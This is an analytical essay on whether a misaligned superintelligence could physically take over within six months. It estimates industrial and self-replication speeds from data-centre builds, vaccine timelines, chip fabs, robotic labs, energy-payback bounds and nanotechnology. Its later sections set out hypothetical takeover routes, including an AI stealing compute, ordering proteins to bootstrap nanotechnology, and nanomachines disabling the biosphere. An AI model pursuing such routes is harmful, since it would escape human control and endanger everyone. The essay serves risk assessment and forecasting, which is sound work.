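Defenders can cite a more dramatic example, Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's xAI built in 2024 to train AI models. It held 100,000 Nvidia chips. Charles Liang, chief executive of Supermicro, which supplied equipment for it, told Fortune (2025) that the job took 122 days and would usually take a year or longer. Training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived, according to an Nvidia announcement carried by TechPowerUp.

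The size of the saving depends on how long such a project usually takes. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the normal time at four years, three for planning and one for shipping and installing the equipment. Finishing in 122 days therefore cut 67% from Liang's one year but 92% from Huang's four. The article also treats the 19 days as though they covered the whole project. That mistake would imply that xAI removed 98.7% of the delay, which is about the reduction needed to finish a thirty-year job in six months, as the forecast requires. Liang and Huang both sell equipment to xAI, so they also have some reason to praise its speed.

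Planning time clearly fell a great deal, and installation time probably did too. Other delays were method-bound, and xAI avoided them by choosing other methods. It took over a dormant industrial building, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes, so nobody had to build the outer structure. Portable gas generators on the site supplied much of the electricity, according to Lockwood, so less of the work depended on a new grid connection.

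xAI also built Colossus using chips and a building that already existed. The 122 days don't include the months chipmakers had already spent making the 100,000 processors, or the years spent on the building. A superintelligence could also buy finished chips and use empty buildings, but only until it ran out of them, so xAI's record is better evidence of how long the first such data centre would take than of how long the hundredth would.

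xAI then doubled the system to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days. That is a quarter less time than the first half took, although the team had just done the same job on the same site. We can't tell from this whether equipment, electricity or people held up the second half, and an itemised schedule would be more useful here than another headline figure.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The 2020 race for a COVID-19 vaccine is better documented. New vaccines often take about ten years to develop, and the fastest before then, for mumps, took about four. Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States on 18 December, 342 days after scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January.

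| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Published genome to final design | 2 |
| Final design to first volunteer | 63 |
| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to authorisation | 144 |

The COVID-19 vaccine took 77% less time than the mumps vaccine and 91% less than a ten-year schedule. Anyone who said in January 2020 that a vaccine couldn't arrive within a year was wrong, and some experts came close to making that claim.

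Most of the time saved came from removing waits between steps. Governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies prepared the next trial while the last one was still running, and regulators read results as they came in. Tens of thousands of people volunteered within months. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because a trial has to wait for some participants to catch the disease, and in late 2020 they caught it quickly.

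The waits inside the trial shrank much less. Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart. Moderna counted infections from two weeks after the second dose, since the body needs time to build up protection, and the American regulator wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after that dose. The 28 days and the two months of follow-up add up to nearly three months, more than half of the last stage.

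People chose the two-month follow-up, and a misaligned AI might not care about side effects. Researchers could also have infected volunteers deliberately instead of waiting for them to fall ill. A defender who names these alternatives has answered part of the objection. But Kelly's point about calendar time still applies to an AI that needs to know whether protection lasts, unless it finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts the answer.

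The first row of the table complicates the argument for both sides. The design took two days, so a superintelligence that did it in one second would have saved less than 1% of the total. But it took only two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and working out how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine imitates. A superintelligence might have shortened those years a lot, but the total excludes them because it is counted from 11 January.

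### How long does a wafer spend waiting?

Inside a fab, the chip industry already measures something close to the removable share. Managers divide the total time a wafer spends in production by its raw process time, meaning the time it would need if it never had to wait. They call the result the X-factor:

X = total cycle time / raw process time

A fab's X-factor is its total cycle time divided by its processing time. At 3X, wafers spend two hours queuing or moving for every hour of processing (FabTime, 2007). The share of time spent queuing or moving is 1 − 1/X, which is 67% at 3X and 80% at 5X. Managers also count days per mask layer, where a layer is one of the patterns a fab builds up on the wafer. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, SemiWiki forum member jms_embedded collected published figures of one to two days per layer and X-factors of three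 to five. At those rates, each layer needs between 5 and 16 hours of processing.

*Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (Manafzadeh Dizbin, 2020) analyses 2018 records from a Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, that makes sensors for cars and consumer electronics. The plant moves wafers in boxes of about 25, called lots, through hundreds of steps on 500 machines. Most lots took between 15 and 100 days, and half of them spent more than 70% of that time waiting.

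If a lot spends sixty days in the plant and waits for 70% of that time, it spends forty-two days waiting and eighteen inside machines, so its X-factor is 60/18, or about 3.3. Fabs sometimes have staff carry an urgent lot from machine to machine ahead of the others, and FabTime puts such lots at about 1.2X in well-run fabs. At that rate, the lot would finish in 21.6 days, which would cut the delay by 64% without changing any process.

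If a defender says that 90% of the delay is removable, the lot would have to finish in six days. Removing all the waiting still leaves eighteen days, so processing would have to take a third of the time it does now. Some of that reduction may be possible without new chemistry, because Manafzadeh Dizbin's processing times can include breakdowns, changes of settings, and loading and unloading. But the defender now has to explain what would change inside the machines.

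Human limits don't account for all forty-two days of waiting. In INFICON's *Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors*, fabs reporting what lengthened their cycle times mentioned broken or unavailable machines 50 times, heavily loaded machines 46 times and irregular timing 41 times. Slow workers aren't among the main categories.

Heavily loaded machines cause queues whoever runs the factory. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, lots arrive at one machine at random, the processing times are random too, and the machine is busy for a share u of the time. The ratio of total time to processing time is then

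X = 1/(1 − u)

| Share of time the machine is busy | X-factor | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 90% |

A real fab is more complicated than this, but the trade-off is the same. Its owner could nearly eliminate waiting by starting fewer wafers. As EmbeddedRelated points out, nobody would like the result, because the factory would produce less. Chipmaking machines are very expensive, so owners keep them busy and let the wafers wait.

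A superintelligence could shorten the queues without starting fewer wafers if it scheduled the lots more evenly or predicted breakdowns. With perfectly regular arrivals and processing times, the model has no queue. So intelligence could remove some of the waiting, but how much depends on what the AI wants. If it needs one lot of special chips quickly, it can send that lot to the front of every queue, which makes the other lots wait longer. If it wants as many chips as possible from the world's existing fabs, it has the same reason to keep the machines busy as their present owners do.

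### IBM's one-day chip line

In 1970 Bill Harding, a manager at IBM, set out to remove nearly all the waiting from chipmaking by building an automated line that would turn a bare wafer into finished memory chips within a day. On IBM's existing line in East Fishkill, New York, workers moved wafers between dozens of manual stations. The process took more than a month, but the wafers were being worked on for less than 48 hours of that time.

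Harding's team first went through the process step by step and found that they could speed up some steps and, if wafers moved on quickly enough, skip others, particularly chemical cleaning. These changes cut the raw process time to under 15 hours. The team then built five sealed sections of machinery and a small monorail that carried wafers one at a time to the machine that printed the patterns. A trained operator still had to line up each wafer before exposure.

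The project, called SWIFT, made five continuous runs between mid-1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting twelve days. It averaged five hours per layer. The memory chip needed four patterned layers, so a wafer took roughly twenty hours.

| Stage | Hours per wafer |
|---|---|
| Existing line, total | more than 700 |
| Existing line, processing only | under 48 |
| SWIFT, processing only | under 15 |
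| SWIFT, total | about 20 |

SWIFT removed about 97% of the original time, and ordinary engineers did it with 1970s computers. Of these cases, it is the best evidence for the no-human-limits claim, because a sceptic can't say that processing silicon inherently takes a month. SWIFT also shows that human-bound and method-bound delay can be hard to separate, since some of the cleaning was necessary only because the wafers had been left waiting.

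IBM's engineers cut the processing time itself by about 69%, slightly more than our defender needs to cut from the eighteen machine days in Reutlingen. A defender could therefore fairly cite SWIFT as a precedent. But IBM's chip had four patterns and was made on wafers little more than three centimetres across. Lots in Reutlingen go through 13 to 43 layers, and nobody has shown that the same share of their processing is unnecessary.

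Modern fabs have adopted much of SWIFT's automation but are slower. The fastest now take about 19 hours per layer and the average is about 36, compared with five for SWIFT. More complicated chips explain some of the gap. The rest is hard to attribute to people carrying boxes of wafers, because many fabs no longer move them by hand.

### Factories without workers

IBM later built a line in East Fishkill that handles larger wafers and can run unattended, according to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count*. Michael Passow, an IBM engineering manager, told eWeek that fully automating a chip plant cost $100 million or more. His main reason for removing people was that they make mistakes. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) lists "lights out" fabs, which run with no people inside, among the industry's challenges through 2028, and mentions less contamination as the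 benefit. It lists wasted waiting time as a separate challenge, so removing the last workers from a fab evidently doesn't eliminate the waiting.

In other industries, unstaffed factories gain mostly from longer hours. For years, the Japanese company Fanuc has run robot-making lines without workers for weeks at a time. A machine that used to run for one forty-hour shift a week can run for up to 168 hours, 4.2 times as long, but it still takes the same time to cut each part. Chip fabs already run day and night, so they wouldn't gain those extra hours.

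One of the most common reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence to be fast is that it wouldn't sleep. Over a whole week, working around the clock would make a factory that runs one shift about four times faster, but would barely speed up one that already runs continuously. Anyone defending a hundredfold speedup needs other reasons for the rest.

### Laboratories without chemists

Autonomous laboratories are a more direct test of the claim because they automate some of the thinking as well as the physical work. Robots carry out the experiments, and a program uses the results to choose the next ones.

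Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported an early example in 2020. A wheeled robot moved around an ordinary chemistry laboratory, mixing and testing catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It did 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten ingredients, and found mixtures about six times as active as its starting mixture. It worked about 21.5 hours a day and spent most of the rest recharging. The chemists estimated that a person would have needed months.

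If that estimate is right, most of the time a chemist would spend on such a search comes from human limits. But the robot's longer working days account for only about a 2.7-fold speedup over an eight-hour day. The rest of the speedup came from handling samples steadily and from doing work so repetitive that few chemists would want to do it by hand. The comparison with a person is also an estimate, because the group didn't run a human team alongside the robot, which would have been a much better test.

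In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and disputed that the materials were new, partly because they thought the automated analysis had misidentified some of them. The robots mixed and heated the powders quickly, but if experts then need months to find out what the robots made, a fair measurement of the speed-up has to include those months.

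In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that connected a general-purpose AI, GPT-5, to laboratory robots. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing protein without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next set. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a particular protein by 40%. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures.

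The companies' main result was a lower cost, which doesn't measure the speed-up over human scientists. The number of rounds is more informative, because each round had to wait for the one before it, however many mixtures the robots could test at once. A defender can reasonably point out that six rounds is few for a search of that size, though a sceptic can reply that a better designer would still have to wait for the protein to form in every round.

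A 2025 result from North Carolina State University shows most clearly what can happen to a delay that remains after automation. Milad Abolhasani's group makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, by pumping ingredients through a narrow channel. The group's laboratory already ran itself, but for each experiment it set the flow, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the product. No chemist caused this wait, so a sceptic could have cited it as proof that the chemistry set the pace.

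Abolhasani's group then changed the method so that the system varies the ingredients continuously and measures the stream about every half second during the reaction. The researchers reported at least ten times as much data in the same period. A defender of the claim should respond this way when a delay remains after people are removed from the process. The group named another method, built it and measured the gain, and the measurement could have shown no improvement. But the reaction itself is no faster, so crystals that need to react for ten minutes still take that long to make.

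## How short can physical delays become?

A job's physical floor is the time it would still take, using whatever methods the builder is allowed, if people caused none of the delay. For Abolhasani's crystals, that is the minutes they need to react. Several people have tried to calculate the floor for building machines that build more machines, the job that matters most to many takeover forecasts. They get answers ranging from about a year to about a hundred seconds, mostly because they allow different methods.

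Estimates usually give the doubling time of a self-expanding stock of machines. In six months, a stock that doubles once a year grows by about 41%, while one that doubles every sixteen days grows more than 2,000-fold.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar ask how fast robots could multiply once AI controls them as well as people control their own bodies. They expect AIs to first produce a one-off gain of about tenfold in physical output by directing human workers. They then assume today's physical technology and estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double for the first time.

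One way to estimate how fast industry could double is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If all that output consisted of more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AIs could cut that time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

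The other way starts from wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and produced twice as much per hour would earn $240,000, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing stock of robots needs new factories, which have to pay for themselves in a year or two instead of ten. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it at the usual pace. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI planning might bring it back down to one.

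Both estimates are based on prices, which depend on wages and scarcity as well as physics. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", somewhat longer than the one-year estimate in their main text.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to grow faster as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, so they guess that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. They also estimate that sunlight could power about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. By the time the stock reached that size, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning curve. The last figure is implausible for a factory copying itself. A learning curve doesn't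 account for physical delays such as how long steel takes to cool, so it can't set a lower limit on the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate that limit instead.

### Is biology fast or slow?

At 29°C a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. With enough food and no deaths, two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling in number every day or slightly longer. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Bacteria can double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains, since bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines.

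*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives some support to the LessWrong reader who rejected animal rates as an upper bound on speed. It suggests treating biology as a benchmark for the "minimum performance" to expect from artificial replicators. Unlike a factory, flies also have to find mates and avoid predators.

But flies have an advantage over factories because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. Some algae grow without such food and still double every couple of hours. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or send energy over long distances. Flies and algae therefore show that organisms like them can be produced within days or hours, but they don't set an upper or lower limit on how fast a power grid could be built.

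One LessWrong reader suggested a way to bridge this gap. Small creatures would multiply as fast as flies, then merge into large "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis, and the biorobots would build ordinary mines and factories. The proposal is specific, but nobody has shown that it works.

Freitas and Merkle tried to find a general rule. They collected replication times for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed, and fitted the line

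t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is the replicator's mass in kilograms. A one-milligram creature, about the weight of a fruit fly, comes out at 6.5 days, a one-kilogram creature at about seven months, and a 100-tonne factory at ten years. NASA's proposal from the early 1980s for a self-copying factory on the Moon had about that mass and a replication time of one year. Freitas and Merkle describe this as close to the line, which it is on a chart covering nearly twenty powers of ten in mass. For someone forecasting a takeover, a tenfold error is the difference between this year and the next decade.

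Copying speed also depends on more than mass. A small LEGO robot copies itself far faster than the line predicts, and Freitas and Merkle list reasons why a machine might, such as having few parts or using ready-made ones. They think nanotechnology could probably copy itself ten to a hundred times faster than biology at the same size. Yet an assembler they designed would be at least a thousand times slower than biology. The rule is a reasonable first guess when we know only a machine's weight.

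### What an economy needs from itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much better data. He works from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables of the buildings and machines each one holds. He asks how fast the American economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced all its workers and all its output went into further growth, assuming no other new technology.

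Suppose the whole economy were one workshop with machines worth 100, which produces 60 worth of machines and parts a year. It uses up 15 of these in production, and another 5 replace machines that wear out. The remaining 40 can expand the workshop, so it grows by 40% a year. With hundreds of industries the same accounting becomes

x = Ax + Dx + λKx

Here x lists every industry's output, Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and λKx is the new capital needed to grow at rate λ. The economy's maximum growth rate is the highest λ at which every industry can supply the others. At that rate, the economy's doubling time is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ.

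Binder finds, using tables covering 402 industries, that output could double roughly every year. In a longer series of posts, he also works out a more favourable case, in which factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency and remove equipment that only serves human workers.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix of fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
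| Electricity from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

Energy limits this economy more than anything else, but free energy would raise the first rate only to about 1.5, because industries such as steel and machine tools would then be the main limit.

Using only these known methods, nobody can grow faster than 1.15 a year. A sceptic can cite that rate as a limit, while a defender can treat it as a starting point because a superintelligence would presumably find better methods. But the economy can't begin at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling and two more for its second. A six-month takeover that depends on expanding industry therefore needs new methods, though some takeovers might not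 require more industry than already exists.

### Why growth can't outrun energy payback

To find out what better methods could achieve, Binder calculates energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days.

Call the payback time τ, and suppose all the panels together produce power P. Building one more watt of capacity takes as much energy as a watt supplies in time τ. To grow at rate λ, the owner has to add λP watts in each unit of time, and this uses λPτ of energy. The panels supply only P, so

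λPτ ≤ P, and therefore λ ≤ 1/τ

The doubling time can't be shorter than τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The panel above can therefore grow in number by at most 10% a day, with a doubling time of at least 6.9 days. This minimum is shorter than the payback time because panels that start working on the first day help power the production of later ones.

This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the owner is. A superintelligence could reduce τ by designing a better panel, but it would still have to obey the inequality. It could also exceed the limit for a while by taking energy from power stations that people have already built. The bound applies to a system that has to supply the energy for its own growth, which any system must do once it is much larger than whatever it started from.

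### Solar power sent 1,000 kilometres

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive outdoors for twenty-five years. That durability is mostly wasted if the stock of panels doubles every few weeks, so Binder designs everything to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.08 MJ to make, and supplies 40 watts averaged over day and night. It generates as much energy as it took to make in 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

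Most users also want power at night and outside the desert, so Binder adds batteries that run on iron ore and air, and an aluminium power line on steel towers. The figures below are for power delivered 1,000 km away.

| Part of the system | Energy to build it (MJ per watt delivered) | Contribution to payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
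| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.900 | 10.4 |

A payback time of 10.4 days allows the system to double in about 7 days. Moving the power takes more energy than capturing it, so payback depends heavily on distance. It falls to 4.3 days if the user is next to the panels and rises to 28.4 days if the user is 3,000 km away.

Part of the 10.4-day payback time comes from inefficient chemistry. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning natural materials such as iron ore into finished ones such as steel. If every process in the design reached its minimum, payback would take 3.4 days and the system could double in 2.4 days. The other seven days of payback time are method-bound, because better processes could in principle remove them. However, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy.

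The remaining 3.4 days apply to only one design, though they look like a limit set by physical law. A thinner film or a shorter power line would need less material and so less energy. Binder doesn't claim to have ruled out every other design.

He also warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. An AI model, Claude, helped him develop the design. Nobody yet makes these perovskite films on a commercial scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that works for a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests so far. But the energy is spread over many materials, so one wrong figure probably wouldn't change the answer much. A payback time of around ten days seems believable if the system works.

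### Factories, lags and transport

The builders also need smelters, kilns and chip factories. The energy used to build a smelter is normally spread over decades of metal production. But in an economy growing at rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so the energy used to build it has been spread over little output.

Binder estimates how long each machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. For an aluminium smelting cell this takes about 16 days, and for a factory making the silicon switches in the converters it takes 151. If a production step adds τᵢ to the payback time and its machine takes bᵢ to break even in this way, the step really adds τᵢ(1 + λbᵢ). Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time of τ₀ + λC, where τ₀ is the 10.4 days from before and C is the sum of every τᵢbᵢ. Since growth at the limit satisfies λτ = 1,

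Cλ² + τ₀λ = 1

With C at 154 square days, λ is 0.054 a day and the doubling time rises from 7 days to 13.

Time lags lengthen the doubling time further. Energy spent ℓ days before a panel starts working could have gone into growth during those days, so it counts as e^(λℓ) times as much energy, where λ is the growth rate. At Binder's final growth rate, energy spent ten days early counts for about 55% more. He includes the time needed to process materials and to build each factory. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest up to five, because their linings crack if they warm up too quickly. With these lags, the doubling time reaches 16 days.

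| Design | Energy payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no batteries | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Used on site, with batteries | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

In the top row, payback takes under two days but doubling takes more than nine, so an even better panel would hardly shorten the doubling time.

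These figures assume that all the factories stand side by side. If materials have to travel, each link in the supply chain adds a delay, and most of the energy passes through two or three links. A few days per link would exceed the processing time. But Binder finds that even with twelve days on every link, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

The factories are a shakier part of the estimate, because Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could do each job for a year. When he repeated the calculation for the 1,000 km system with batteries, using the amount of capital that today's industries have, the doubling time before lags rose from 13 days to 32. Most of the improvement over today's economy therefore doesn't depend on Claude's hypothetical factories.

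### Which of the steps could a better method avoid?

Binder lists the slowest steps in making and installing the system, assuming robots do the work and nothing waits in a queue. These steps can be sorted by whether another process could avoid the delay.

| Step | Days | What takes the time | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining copper and nickel | 7 | A low current, which stops the metal growing in spikes | Method-bound |
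| Installing batteries | 2 | Installation, first charge and waiting for sunrise | Method-bound, except for the sunrise |
| Putting up the power line | 1.5 | Raising and testing each span | Method-bound |
| Laying panels | 1 | Layout and waiting for sunrise | Method-bound, except for the sunrise |
| Firing porcelain insulators | 1 | Heating and cooling the kiln | Method-bound |
| Smelting aluminium | 1 | Metal passing through the molten bath | Method-bound |
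| Cooling cast steel | 0.75 | Heat escaping into the air | Mostly method-bound |
| Cracking feedstock for plastics | 0.5 | The chemical reaction | Method-bound |

Binder calls the day-night cycle a hard floor, and intelligence can't make the Sun rise sooner. But a nuclear reactor can run at night, so physics imposes this delay only on someone who has already chosen solar panels on the ground. The delay for cooling steel is partly fixed by physics. Heat takes some time to leave the steel by any method, but thinner pieces or a water spray would shorten the eighteen hours.

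Copper refining takes a week, much longer than any other step, but it hardly affects the doubling time. Only about 4% of the system's energy goes into the thin copper and nickel parts that wait for it, while about two-thirds waits a day or two for installation and sunrise. To judge whether a slow step matters, a critic has to consider how much of the system depends on it as well as how long it takes.

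Almost all of the sixteen days comes from the methods used, so a defender has plenty of room to hope for better ones. But they must also account for the equipment each better method needs, and for the energy and time that equipment requires.

### What sixteen days leaves out

Binder's sixteen-day limit covers only energy. Other industries could be slower, so leaving them out can only make the whole economy look faster than it would be. Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow it much, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from basic physics.

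A LessWrong reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck even for an economy that doubled once a year. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that starting more factories early could compensate for slow construction. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail.

That reply is reasonable for yearly doubling but much weaker for doubling every sixteen days. At that rate, an economy would double about 36 times in the 584 days that building a chip factory took on average in Japan, the fastest region in VerWey's survey. To have enough factories ready, it would need to start building for an economy tens of billions of times its own size, which is impossible. So it would have to build chip factories far faster than anyone does now, manage with the chips and factories it started with, or grow more slowly.

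The panel design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium only at around 100 terawatts, while the world uses about 18 terawatts today. Binder notes that seawater contains far more iodine and that other designs could probably do without caesium.

Binder also sets aside atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines place individual atoms or molecules where a design requires them. Nanomachines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and conductors, so they would still take weeks to double. But if they used power where they collected it, the main energy requirement would be making the panel itself. In that case, Binder can't use energy limits to rule out a doubling time of several days.

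### Machines that copy themselves in minutes

Nanotechnology's pioneers have published figures much shorter than several days. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considers machines that eat living things to make copies of themselves. He reports Eric Drexler's calculation that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, and adds his own estimates.

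| Replicator | Time to make a copy |
|---|---|
| Freitas's minimal assembler, with arms at their highest speed | 1 second |
| Freitas's minimal assembler | 100 seconds |
| The fastest bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Drexler's molecular manufacturing system | 17 minutes |
| Drexler's desktop factory, about 1 kg | 1 hour |

Of the five, only the bacteria exist. The desktop factory's figure comes from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and holds only if the factory can make all of its own parts.

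Freitas starts from an arm that Drexler designed to place about a million molecules per second. A very simple assembler might contain 70 million atoms. If each placement added a single atom, two arms could build a copy in 35 seconds, though Freitas suggests a minimum of about 100 seconds. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but he thinks that is probably unachievable because the machine would get too hot and make too many mistakes.

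A million operations a second isn't absurd in itself, since a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, as Drexler pointed out in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. But an enzyme repeats one reaction, while an assembler has to do many different ones in the right order. Replication also takes more than placing atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a simpler system that could build something as complex as itself in about a day, but notes that nobody has said how the copy would get out without disturbing the inside of its parent.

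The energy limit applies to these machines too. Freitas expects foreseeable designs to use about 100 MJ for each kilogram they build, and one assembler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would use at least 3,800 MJ. At 100 MJ, a machine that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would need 100 kilowatts per kilogram. Binder's film supplies 40 watts per square metre, enough for only 0.4 grams of such machines per square metre. Spread evenly, they would form a layer of diamond about a tenth of a micrometre thick, and Binder thinks a panel has to be several times thicker than that to catch most of the light. Machines powered by sunlight could therefore double in minutes only while they were spread extremely thin. Freitas gets a similar result for machines that use air and sunlight, in which those a tenth of a micrometre across would take 1,000 seconds to copy themselves and those ten times as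 wide would take 10,000.

Drexler thought that very careful chemistry might waste as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram. Machines that make diamond from carbon dioxide would still face the limit, because the diamond itself stores about 33 MJ per kilogram. The limit constrains machines that consume plants less. According to Freitas, the plants on an average square metre of land hold about ten times the energy that bright sunlight delivers in a day, and they already contain carbon in a useful form.

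### The heat limit

Machines that eat plants run into another limit, because they have to get rid of their waste heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that depends on its temperature. If the machines release energy E and the surface isn't to get hotter than T, they need at least

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, and S is the heat arriving from the Sun. Freitas had used the same kind of heat balance in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) to estimate an upper limit on the total mass of active nanorobots.

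At 100 MJ per kilogram, converting all living matter while warming the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months. Allowing an average surface temperature of 27°C shortens this to about seven months. At Drexler's figure of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines need, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve that figure.

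Of all the delays calculated here, this one comes closest to being set by physical law, since no machine can make the Earth radiate heat faster at a given temperature. But it limits how fast machines could consume the whole biosphere, which a takeover wouldn't require. In the seven-month case, heat doesn't slow the machines until together they weigh about 50 million tonnes. If each machine took 100 seconds to copy itself and always had food within reach, a single machine's descendants could in theory reach that mass within three hours. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place, but releasing them at a million places would cut this to 40 minutes.

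McCluskey made a similar objection to Freitas's argument. The machines could first cut living things into pieces small enough to disable them and leave most of the energy-intensive work for later. People would regard this as total destruction, and it would happen before the machines produced most of the heat.

Known physical laws don't seem to rule out a takeover within six months. They hardly rule out one within a week, if someone already has a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds and can live on almost anything. Those 100 seconds don't include the time needed to design and build the first machine, and whether anyone could design it mostly by simulation is a separate dispute.

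### Possible and likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that calculations like Binder's show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He doesn't elaborate, but he is right. A floor of sixteen days rules out doubling every week with that design, but the real doubling time could still be sixteen days or sixteen months, or the doubling might never happen.

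Binder argues separately that rapid growth is likely. A country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer and better armed than one that banned them, so he expects someone to allow them. This is a decent reason to expect the growth eventually, but it concerns the motives of governments and companies over many years and doesn't show that a misaligned superintelligence could start and finish the process within six months.

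For that, the defender also needs to know how long the first working system would take and how big it would be. If it takes t₀ to get started, and the system then has to double n times with doubling time t_d, the total is

t₀ + n × t_d

Suppose a superintelligence starts with one gigawatt of Binder's solar power, about as much as a large power station, and wants to match the world's current 18 terawatts. That takes about fourteen doublings, or 226 days at sixteen days each, so it would miss the six-month deadline even if t₀ were zero. Starting with 100 gigawatts, it would need about 120 days, leaving two months to design the system, build the first factories and lay the first 100 gigawatts of panels. If it could take control with far less than 18 terawatts, it would need fewer doublings.

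## What speeds have advocates predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Lakatos judged a research programme by its record, and people have published forecasts about machine intelligence and the physical world since at least 1998. But almost all of these forecasts are about what will happen once AIs can do all of AI research, or once an AI is far smarter than people, and neither has happened yet.

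### Forecasts from 1998 to 2026

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a range of views about what happens when AIs start improving AIs. In the slowest, extra thinking brings so little benefit that life goes on mostly as before. In a middle view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AIs gradually speed up the whole economy. Hanson predicted in 1998 that world output would eventually double every one to twelve months. Over six months, output would grow by 41% at the slowest of these rates and 64-fold at the fastest.

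Yudkowsky defends a much faster scenario. When he argued for it in a 2008 debate with Hanson, he said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. In the 2013 version, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. It becomes able to predict protein structures, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It uses these proteins to build molecular factories, and "shortly afterward" it has nanotechnology.

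Yudkowsky mentions that some of the laboratories deliver within seventy-two hours, which makes this prediction more specific. If each round of experiments has to wait three days for its proteins, an AI can fit at most sixty rounds into six months, even with no time for testing. Anyone who thinks that nanotechnology needs thousands of rounds in sequence therefore disagrees with him on a specific point.

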